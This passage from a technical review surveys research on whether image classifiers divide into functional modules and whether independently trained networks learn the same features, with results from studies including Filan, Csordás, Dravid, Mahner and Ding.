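Every network divided more cleanly than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the differences are small, at most about five percentage points. Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, has the lowest share by far. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its branched design. Its shuffled copies score almost the same, which supports this explanation.

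The result also depends on how the network was trained. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout or pruning, 68% of the weight left the average group, compared with 32% in its shuffled copies. With both dropout and pruning, 53% left the average group, compared with 66% in the shuffled copies, and all five networks divided more cleanly than every copy. It is surprising that dropout helps, since a network that can't rely on single units would seem likely to spread its connections more widely.

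Some structure seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random pixels with random labels. The networks that couldn't learn the labels divided no more cleanly than their shuffled copies, so the training procedure doesn't create groups automatically. Ten networks trained on a smaller random dataset without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten divided more cleanly than their shuffled copies.

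Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a task can be done independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum. Before pruning, all five networks divided more cleanly than their shuffled copies. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit, two of five did. Training on a mix of two unrelated image collections should also encourage separate groups, but it gave n-cuts between those for the two collections alone. The explanation may therefore apply to parallel steps within one image but not to different kinds of image.

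### Whether the groups have jobs

Even a clean division of the weights is of little use for understanding a network if the groups have no recognisable function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups had such functions without relying on human interpretation. They divided networks by spectral clustering, split each group by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

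The researchers looked for groups that were important, meaning that removing the group lowers accuracy a lot, and coherent, meaning that its units respond to related things. They measured coherence in several ways. In one, they optimised a single image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can do this only if the units have something in common. In another, they removed the group and checked whether accuracy fell much more for some categories than for others.

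To compare an average group with random ones, they computed

effect = average of 2x / (x + μ)

where x is the group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. An effect of 1 means no difference. They also computed a statistic that is sensitive to groups with exceptionally high scores and comes to about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones. The table gives results for groups found from the weights of the whole network.

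| Network | Exceptionally important groups (random: 0.98) | Average importance (random: 1) | Average difference between categories (random: 1) | Average response to one image (random: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 0.407 | 0.871 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.790 | 1.043 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 0.957 | not given |

All three networks have more highly important groups than chance would produce, but in two of them the average group matters less than a random group of units. The method therefore finds a few groups worth examining among many that are not. Hod and colleagues recommend using it as a screening tool, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

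The groups are also less specific to categories than random groups are. This counts against modules for categories such as "dog" or "car", but not against modules for features that many categories share, such as fur. The images give some support for feature modules in VGG-16, though an effect of 1.043 means the average group responds only about 9% more strongly than random ones.

The researchers also grouped units by how strongly their activations were correlated. In VGG-16 this made little difference to the response, but in the CIFAR-10 network the effect reached 1.379, meaning that one image drove the average group more than twice as strongly as a random group. But that comparison is close to circular, because strongly correlated units should be easy to drive with a single image.

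In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) raise a more basic difficulty about what it means for two units to belong together. They grouped units in small, fully connected networks by eight measures of similarity. Some compare how the units respond to changes in the input ("upstream"), and others compare how the units affect the output ("downstream"). Measures of the same type usually produced similar groups, but the groups from upstream and downstream measures had very little in common.

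A scene classifier could easily show the same pattern. Units for snow and for pine trees might fire on many of the same photographs, while the snow unit mainly raises the score for ski resorts and the tree unit mainly raises the score for forests. Grouping units by their inputs would then put these two in the same module, but grouping them by their effects would separate them. If so, the snow unit does not belong to a single correct module, even when nothing is wrong with the data or the algorithm.

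### Learned weight masks

Groups of units may also be too coarse, because a network can use the same unit for two tasks but different weights into and out of it for each. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights.

Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask, which keeps some weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Each weight i has an adjustable number lᵢ, and the chance of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). Training starts with this chance at 0.9, repeatedly samples masks, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

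loss = error on the chosen task + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so only weights that help with the task should remain. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose chance of being kept is above one half. The mask can only keep or remove weights, so it can't rescale them into a new solution. Choosing among millions of weights still allows considerable freedom, however.

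Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different jobs and reuse the same weights when a job recurs, as a modular system should. They found much more specialization than reuse.

To test reuse, the researchers trained a network to add one pair of numbers, a and b, and another pair, c and d, through separate inputs and outputs. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it for both pairs. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on that pair but was still 94% on the other, so the network had mostly learned addition separately for each pair.

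A test with scrambled MNIST digits gave a similar result. Each new task rearranged the pixels differently, so a network needed only a new first layer to undo the scrambling. But it learned mostly new weights in the later layers until it ran out of free ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending information to a shared module is harder for a network to learn than building a second copy.

Convolutional networks avoid one form of this duplication because each filter applies the same weights at every position. But InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which is the kind of repetition these experiments would lead us to expect. When a network repeats a function in this way, someone trying to understand it has to find several circuits for that function.

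Csordás and colleagues also tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, including a 110-layer ResNet. They learned one mask using all ten categories, then one for each category using only photographs from the other nine. They kept the final layer's mask fixed so that the missing category could still receive a score. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing category but changed little on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

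They took this as evidence that each category depends on weights no other category needs. Those weights are probably less exclusive than the test suggests. With no airplanes in the training photographs, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training can reduce the error by removing weights that raise the airplane score, whether or not those weights do a separate job. A fairer test would keep the airplane photographs and try to remove the same weights while preserving accuracy on every category. The pattern of mistakes does suggest, however, that the network continues to detect the sky after losing its ability to recognise airplanes.

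### How much separation in the wiring is enough

Real classifiers have at least some structural modularity, so it would help to know how much modularity produces separate functions. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a small network whose structural modularity they could control. It has two halves of 100 units each. Every unit is connected to all the others in its own half, and they set the fraction p of possible connections between the halves that are present.

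Each half receives one handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network must output one of them, and otherwise it must output the other. Each half only has to pass the other half one piece of information, whether its digit is odd or even, so the halves could specialise almost completely and still do the task.

Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a common score, Q, which compares the share of connections inside the halves with the share expected by chance. For this network,

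Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so Q is 0 when everything is connected and approaches ½ as the connections between the halves disappear. They measured functional specialisation in three ways. One retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit each half could identify. Another learned a weight mask for each digit and counted how many of the surviving weights lay in each half. The third checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed. Each measure became a score comparing a half's result for its own digit with its result for the other one:

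specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

The retraining and activity measures of specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, at a Q above 0.49. The mask measure rose more gradually but stayed low until p was below about 0.11. At a Q of 0.35, which looks like substantial separation, the halves had little or no specialisation.

In the n-cut's terms, a p of 0.01 means that about 1% of the connections attached to each half lead out of it, and a p of 0.11 means about 10%. In the six ImageNet classifiers, 24% to 66% of the weight attached to the average group leads out of it. The comparison is rough, because Béna and Goodman counted connections in a tiny network with two groups, while Filan and colleagues added up weights in large networks with twelve. Still, the classifiers are so far from the range where specialisation appeared that finding groups in their weights is, by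 itself, poor evidence that the groups do separate jobs.

### Branches in AlexNet and InceptionV1

Some classifiers are designed with some of their units already divided into separate groups. The original AlexNet splits its first two layers into two branches that exchange no information until after those layers, to spread training across two graphics chips. One branch developed black-and-white edge filters and the other colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same division appears each time AlexNet is retrained, as well as in other designs with two early branches and in networks trained on the Places dataset.

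InceptionV1's nine blocks also have parallel branches. In mixed3a and mixed3b, the branch with 5-by-5 filters contains only a small share of the layer's units, and those units are far from a random sample.

| Layer | Units in the 5-by-5 branch | What the branch contains | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | All 9 detectors that compare black and white with colour | Less than 1 in 10⁸ |
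| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | All 30 curve-related units | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

The researchers noticed these patterns before calculating the odds, so the probabilities are somewhat too low, but the patterns would still be unlikely to arise by chance after any reasonable correction. Filter size is a more serious concern. Curves are larger than edges, so curve detectors might concentrate in a branch with larger filters even if separating the branches had no effect.

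*Branch Specialization* notes that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, yet the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors and the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3b has no colour detectors. Filter size alone wouldn't explain this difference, since both branches use the same size. The AlexNet result is better evidence because AlexNet's two branches are built alike.

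Voss and her co-authors suggest that specialisation grows through feedback during training. If the early part of a branch happens to detect slightly more colour, the later part can build better colour detectors, which makes it more useful for the early part to detect colour. The division may also exist in weaker form without branches. They analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and found that the strongest pattern in the connections separates colour from black and white, and the next strongest separates fine detail from coarse.

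This suggests that the branches sharpen a division that training tends to produce anyway, at least for colour. It doesn't extend to whole objects, and the later branches of AlexNet were much harder to interpret. The researchers saw what looked like dozens of small clusters there but couldn't rule out that they were seeing patterns in noise.

InceptionV1's deeper layers are hard to sort by hand because they contain units that respond to several unrelated things. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* therefore sorts features learned by sparse autoencoders, rather than units, in layers mixed4a to mixed4e. It reports that animal features, including ones for animals facing left or right, are concentrated in the 5-by-5 branches from mixed4b onwards, and that colour features are concentrated in a branch with 1-by-1 filters in mixed4d. One circuit runs from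 features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, then to features for dogs' fur and legs in mixed4d, mostly through 5-by-5 branches.

These features are only partly concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch. The animal-face feature has around 40% of its total norm there, and animal-part features in mixed4d have between 40% and 60%. According to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the branch in mixed4c has 64 of 512 units. If norm means Euclidean length, a direction spread evenly over the layer would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its length in the branch. A figure of 60% is well above that, but 40% is only slightly above it. The study also relies on examples instead of classifying all the features. The branches in these layers probably hold a disproportionate share of certain features without containing them entirely.

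*Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) reports that branched networks that generate images, rather than classify them, can also split pictures of animals into components such as fur and whiskers.

### Training networks to be modular

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to encourage a network to divide into groups when ordinary training leaves it mostly undivided. One adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering, which are small when a network divides cleanly. The other assigns each hidden unit one of ten tags, strengthens the connections between units with the same tag, weakens the rest, and then trains the network as usual.

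| Method | Network, after pruning | n-cut, ordinary and modified | Test accuracy, ordinary and modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Small fully connected, shrunken MNIST | 7.11 and 5.51 | 93.4% and 89.6% |
| Tags | Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 and 5.75 | 98.4% and 98.3% |
| Tags | Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 and 10.15 | 99.3% and 99.3% |

Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from the penalty as small, but after pruning, the share of wrong answers rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Tags reduced accuracy very little, but they also had little effect on convolutional networks, where people have looked for eye and wheel detectors.

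Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, criticise a related penalty that pushes weights into preset groups. They say it lowers accuracy and still doesn't give the groups meaningful roles, which fits Béna and Goodman's finding that separate wiring often fails to produce separate functions. Their own method leaves the weights alone and controls which units each image uses. It splits a layer into groups, keeps the group with the strongest activations, and sets the others to zero. The training loss is

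loss = classification error + α × (average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄))

Here q(x) gives the share of image x assigned to each group, and q̄ is the average of those shares over many images. H is the entropy, which is low when one group dominates and high when all have equal shares. The loss therefore favours assigning each image mainly to one group while spreading the images over all the groups. Without the q̄ term, every image could end up in the same group.

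On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that from ordinary training. Categories of the same broad type, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance, though the added term does not refer to categories.

Rossigneux and Haroun also ran a control in which all the groups stayed active during training. The groups still came to respond most strongly to different kinds of image, but they couldn't function alone. A group can therefore be selective without being separable, and an experimenter who only recorded activations would miss the difference.

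Another approach trains a network so that units that behave alike tend to be near each other on an imaginary sheet. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained vision transformers this way on ImageNet-100. They used activation patching, which copies a group's activations from one run of the network into another to measure how much the group affects the output. At the strongest setting they highlight, groups of neighbouring units were 2.79 times as effective as random groups of the same size, though single units were no easier to interpret. Part of the gain may come simply from grouping similar units, whose effects on the output would add up, while those of unrelated units would partly cancel.

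The competition method produces groups of units that run without the other groups, but it divides only one or two of the fully connected layers near the output. All the groups take their input from the same undivided convolutional layers, where any detectors for eyes, wheels and fur would most likely be.

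## Evidence from comparing independently trained networks

Nearly every detector and circuit described so far comes from studying one network at a time. If someone trained InceptionV1 again from different random weights, the new copy might have the same eye detector, might represent eyes across several units, or might have no eye detector at all. Which of these happens affects how much researchers can learn from a network as old as InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues imagined that if features recur everywhere, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it to interpret new networks. Researchers would have to start again with each new network if features rarely recur, and would need to concentrate on the few networks that matter most to society.

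### Similar detectors in several architectures

Researchers widely accept that networks trained independently on natural photographs learn similar features in their first layer. These include Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. The universality claim of 2020 extends this similarity to deeper layers and to the connections between them.

Olah and colleagues showed pictures of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They had also seen a couple of such features in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put much work into comparing networks. Both kinds of detector are simple features from early layers, and Olah and colleagues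 did not know whether these were typical or exceptional.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives more detail about one of the families. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the ResNet each have these detectors as single units, and in each network the family covers every orientation. The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, which is encouraging because nobody chose the networks for this similarity. Even AlexNet trained on Places has three candidate detectors.

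Features that look alike in two networks can still be different. Olah and colleagues pointed out that one network might have a fur detector and another a dog-body detector, and both would fire on many of the same photographs. In their view, a proper test would characterise several features in detail, then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks.

### Three ways to pair units

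Unit numbers mean nothing outside their own network, since training could put a curve detector in any of the 480 places in mixed3b. Researchers therefore run two networks on the same images and compute the correlation between unit i in one and unit j in the other:

r(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations, the bars mark their averages, and σᵢ and σⱼ are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the two activations rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated, whatever their scale.

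The next step is to decide which units to pair. The table shows invented correlations between three units in network A and three in network B.

| | B1 (curves) | B2 (dogs) | B3 (grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (curves) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A2 (fur) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A3 (dog heads) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching pairs each unit in A with its best match in B, even if another unit has the same match. A2 and A3 both pair with B2, and the average correlation is 0.8. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. A3 pairs with B2, which leaves A2, the fur unit, with B3, the grass unit, at a correlation of 0.2, and the average falls to 0.63. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. It keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, and leaves A2 and B3 unmatched.

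The choice of matching method affects the conclusions. With semi-matching, one broad dog unit can be the partner of many narrower ones, which makes the networks look more alike than they are. One-to-one matching makes them look less alike than they are when they use different numbers of units for the same thing. Mutual matching avoids both problems, but it sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated units can be paired if neither has a better match.

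### Networks that differ only in their random start

Recurring units are easiest to look for in networks with the same design and training photographs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random weights. They removed AlexNet's division into branches so that any grouping of units would have to arise during training. The four copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. They recorded every unit's activations on the ImageNet validation photographs and paired units in the same layer across the networks.

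In the first layer, the semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. In all five convolutional layers, some units had an almost perfect counterpart in the other network and others had none. Average agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. To check that correlation wasn't missing more complicated relationships, the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

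When one-to-one matching and semi-matching gave a unit different partners, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and another five, so one-to-one matching would give the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner. They also found evidence that small groups of units carry the same information in different networks even when the individual units differ. For example, two networks might each use three units for the same range of colours but centre them on different shades. No unit would have an exact partner, but either set of three could be computed from the other.

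In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) separated two easily confused claims: that units are special directions in a layer, so arbitrary mixtures of them would not do as well, and that training always arrives at the same units.

One experiment used rotations to test whether individual units matter, in a small convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10. The researchers randomly rotated the first layer's values before the ReLU, so that each unit held a mixture of the original values. They froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Without ReLUs, the next layer could have undone the mixing. Here the ReLU set every negative mixture to zero, and retraining could not recover the lost information. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so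 the network's accuracy depended on the directions of its units.

But training did not settle on one set of units, and many different sets apparently work about equally well. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the normal width and matched each unit in one network with a unit in the other. The average correlation between matched units hardly changed with width. At all but the narrowest widths, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

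Other researchers had reason to think that wide networks were nearly identical apart from the order of their units. If that were true, one could reorder the units of one network to match another, average the weights of the two, and get a network that works. This works more often with wider networks. However, Brown and colleagues found that averaging a trained network with a random one also does less harm when the networks are wide. Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from wide networks tolerating noise.

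Some of the disagreement seems to start near the input. Copying the first two blocks of one network into another, freezing them and training the remaining layers from scratch made the two networks' later units much more correlated. This worked in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. With little extra compute, the method could produce networks whose units are easier to compare, but the result provides little evidence about networks that share no layers.

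The two studies are compatible, because a low average can include a minority of excellent matches. Those matches are the most interesting ones to someone trying to interpret a classifier.

### Rosetta Neurons

In 2023, Dravid and others coined the term "Rosetta Neurons" for units whose activations match in different models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues measured how the number of these units changes as models grow.

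For vision, they compared models that analyse images with models that generate them. They had a diffusion model, which produces pictures from noise, make 50,000 pictures spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and ran those pictures through a model that analyses images. They then resized the two models' activation grids to the same dimensions, correlated every pair of units position by position, and kept the mutual nearest neighbours. Comparing positions makes the test stricter, because a snout unit and an ear unit fire on the same pictures of dogs but at different places, so they would not score well as a pair.

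The vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion weights, or roughly 40,000 to 600,000 units. The number of shared units followed a power law:

R = c × xᵅ

where R is the number of Rosetta Neurons, x is the average number of units in the two models, and c is a constant that depends on the models compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the number of shared units grows more slowly than the models do.

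| Exponent | Shared units after a tenfold increase in units | Their share of all units, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

With a scaling exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units. The larger network has more units that someone could recognise from another network, but they make up a much smaller fraction of its total.

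The fits are very close, with R² values around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three to five model sizes. The points for the largest models also use different families of image generator from the smaller ones, so the change of family could explain some of the trend. This is less likely given that language models gave exponents in the same range, and most of their curves compare the same two families throughout. Loosening the matching rule to accept near-best partners produced more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a similar range.

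A larger model also has more candidates for every match, which might increase the count by itself. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained networks, with three random starts. They found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers scrambled which inputs went with which activations. These controls are good evidence that the matches reflect something the models learned.

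The two results use different measures, which may explain why Brown and colleagues found untrained networks to be more alike than trained ones. Untrained units might all respond partly to something simple, such as brightness, which would raise the average correlation without giving each unit its own counterpart in the other network.

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which features compete for clean units. They rank features by how much each helps the network and let the importance of feature r fall as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s be how strongly feature r stands out from everything else in its best unit. Raising s brings a benefit of importance × log(1 + s), so each improvement is worth less than the one before, and the total of all the s values can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of units, N. The best allocation is

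s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

Under the budget, the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match across networks. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.67.

Reproducing the power law is a weak test of the model, because the model assumes that β is above 1 and can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable β. It also makes a more demanding prediction, that shared units should respond more cleanly to single features as models grow, while the rest stay mixed. To check this in vision, the researchers sampled units from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for each, and asked whether the unit responded to a single coherent feature. The share judged to do so rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others.

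That agrees with the prediction, but the top 20 images show only what makes a unit fire most strongly, and the judge was itself a model. Dravid and colleagues treat these scores as a guide to trends rather than a measurement of any one unit. They also caution that Rosetta Neurons don't capture everything that models share, since some shared computation may not show up in single units.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

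Researchers can compare many more models when they don't have to match single units. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They started from which images each model represents as similar, rather than from units, because they think units have no natural correspondence from one model to another.

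Their collection has 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they took the activations from the layer before the output and turned the distance between every two photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1. They then looked for 50 "dimensions" that reproduce those similarities:

similarity(i, j) ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ

The nonnegative weight wᵢₖ is how strongly photograph i belongs to dimension k. If two photographs of dogs have weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on an "animal" dimension, that dimension contributes 0.72 to their similarity. A dimension is thus a list of weights, one for each photograph. It isn't a unit and doesn't have to be a direction in the layer.

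To score how widely a dimension recurs, the researchers paired dimensions one-to-one between models, squared the cosine similarity of each pair's weights, and averaged the result over the other 161 models. They corrected for the agreement expected from shuffled photographs, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means every model has an exact copy.

The scores for the 8,100 dimensions ran from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model don't agree perfectly, which limits how high a score can be, and the highest score was 64% of that limit. A score in the middle of the range is ambiguous, because the dimension could have a roughly similar counterpart in every model or a close match in only some of them. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to the minimum. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the researchers switched to photographs of objects in cluttered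 scenes.

People recruited online then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no shared object, concept or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, and sometimes an appearance too. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find recognisable parts, since the dimensions that recur across networks are mostly ones people can name.

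But the dimensions that people couldn't name were just as important to the models' similarity structure. Mahner and colleagues measured how much worse the reconstruction became when each dimension was removed, and found almost no correlation with the dimension's universality (0.01). An account that covered only the shared, readable dimensions would leave out much of how a model arranges its images. It is less clear that it would also leave out much of what the model needs for classification, because reconstructing similarities is a different task. Some of the unreadable dimensions may also exist only because the method always produces 50 dimensions.

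A model's design, training objective, training photographs, size and accuracy did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. The result for size doesn't contradict the growth in Rosetta Neurons with model size. Every model was limited to 50 dimensions, so this comparison could not reveal whether larger models share more features in total.

### The same features in different mixtures

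Low matching scores don't necessarily mean that networks learned different features. With superposition, networks could learn the same features but combine them differently in their units, which would lower the scores.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate the size of this effect. Suppose features are independent and have equal variance. If a unit in one network carries only the feature "cat" and its best match in another carries "cat", "car" and "tree" in equal amounts, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent cats. If the second unit mixes n features equally, the correlation is 1/√n. If one unit carries "cat" and "car" equally and the other carries "car" and "tree" equally, the correlation is 0.5.

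To see whether this happens in practice, they trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. Almost every unit's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, even for features that both networks had stored. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the learned features instead of the units. The scores rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-unit networks had kept few of the same features. They used autoencoders with random weights as a control, since a larger and sparser set of numbers might match better for reasons unrelated to superposition.

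Longon and colleagues found a similar increase in the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights. This result is more relevant than the one from the toy networks, which had too few units by design. It suggests that features recur across networks more reliably than units do, which supports the 2020 claim about universal features but makes a catalogue of individual units less useful.

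Two dictionaries trained on the same network can differ, so comparing networks through separately trained dictionaries adds noise. One response is to train a single sparse autoencoder on several models. Mahner and colleagues describe work by Thasarathan and others, who did this with a small set of already trained models to recover one shared set of directions. A common dictionary removes the need to match thousands of features afterwards, but joint training might favour features that can serve several models and make the models look more alike than they are. Adding a network with random weights would be a useful check, because any learned feature it seemed to share with the other models would be suspect.

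### A theorem about hard tasks

Independently trained networks may agree because harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this idea into a theorem about networks with ReLUs or a smoother alternative.

Layers from two independently trained networks can agree in two ways. They are weakly aligned if some linear map, plus a constant, turns one layer's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment seems much easier because a linear map can mix units freely.

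By the theorem, exact weak alignment in two neighbouring layers forces the units in the earlier layer to match, provided the network uses them. A ReLU unit is used if its value crosses zero on some inputs and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU at zero. When a unit's value crosses zero, the next layer's response to further changes in the image shifts abruptly. A linear map can stretch and mix values, but it can't remove the bend or move it to other images. If such a map connects the networks both before and after the ReLU, their bends must occur on the same images, which is possible only if the units correspond.

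The theorem also guarantees a minimum share of matched units:

share matched ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest that a network of that design needs there to solve the task equally well. If a layer has 480 units and the task needs at least 360, at least 75% of the units must match. A second theorem shows that, for minimal networks and hard tasks, weak alignment in the last layer alone implies weak alignment in all the earlier ones.

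Yamins and Nayebi conclude that agreement between networks, and between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for hard enough tasks. But their assumptions are demanding. They acknowledge that two real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so they also prove versions that allow small errors. A minimal network needs all its units, but many classifiers can lose one with little effect on overall accuracy. Nobody knows m for ImageNet, and if m is far below the number of units, the theorem guarantees very little.

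This may be why the theorem and the experiments of Brown and colleagues suggest different conclusions. Widening a network adds units without making the task harder, so d grows and the guaranteed share shrinks. The theorem gives a reason to expect some units to recur, but it doesn't imply that most units in an ordinary classifier will.

### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

Olah and colleagues suggested another test of universality. If an artificial network contained a feature unknown to biologists, and they then found it in an animal, that would be very strong evidence. Curve detectors couldn't provide this test because scientists already believed that brains had them, but some neuroscientists thought that high-low frequency detectors might.

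Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, while mice looked at 5,100 photographs from ImageNet. They trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image. They then used optimisation, much as in feature visualisation, to create 20 images for each cell that differed as much as possible while each kept the predicted response to at least 85% of its maximum.

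Feature visualisation can mislead, but the researchers could check these images by showing them to the same animals. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the single best image, close to the prediction.

For many cells, the 20 images stayed the same on one side and varied on the other. These cells responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field and to almost any piece of a certain texture in the other. To confirm this division, Ding and colleagues built new images with interchangeable texture in only the variable part. These produced 86% of the response to the original set, compared with 31% for images with interchangeable texture throughout.

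In about 77% of cells, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. To test which boundaries the cells preferred, the researchers took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled each bird and its background with stripes of various widths and angles. Almost all cells (99.1%) preferred patches that contained a boundary. In those patches, the stripes on the two sides differed only in width for 39.2% of cells, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Ding and colleagues write that the arrangement "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

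The 2020 suggestion has held up fairly well, with some differences. The mouse cells respond to a particular pattern on the coarse side, while the detectors in InceptionV1 take input from units that respond to smooth texture in general. Only about 6% of the units in mixed3a are high-low frequency detectors, whereas most of the mouse cells prefer finer detail on one side. The bird experiment also used the predictive network rather than mice. That network is convolutional and learned from responses to ImageNet photographs, which might have made its cells look more like units in a classifier. However, a different design of predictive network produced much the same varied images.

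Ding and colleagues let the images vary freely and found the division into two parts without looking for high-low frequency detectors. This makes the resemblance more convincing than if they had tested only for that pattern.

Mahner and colleagues report that models with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects, and which objects people judge to be similar. This result makes it less likely that universal dimensions are only a quirk of how people train classifiers, but it doesn't match any particular unit with a particular cell.

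### Recurring circuits

Finding the same feature in two networks doesn't show that both compute it the same way. A high-low frequency detector could combine separate units for fine and coarse texture, as in InceptionV1, or build on earlier units that respond most strongly to a change of texture in one direction. The two versions might respond almost identically to photographs.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* is a rare paper that compares weights across networks. The OpenAI group repeated its analysis of these detectors' weights on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and found the same two factors as in InceptionV1, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. Wherever one factor excited a detector, the other inhibited it, with nearly symmetrical weights.

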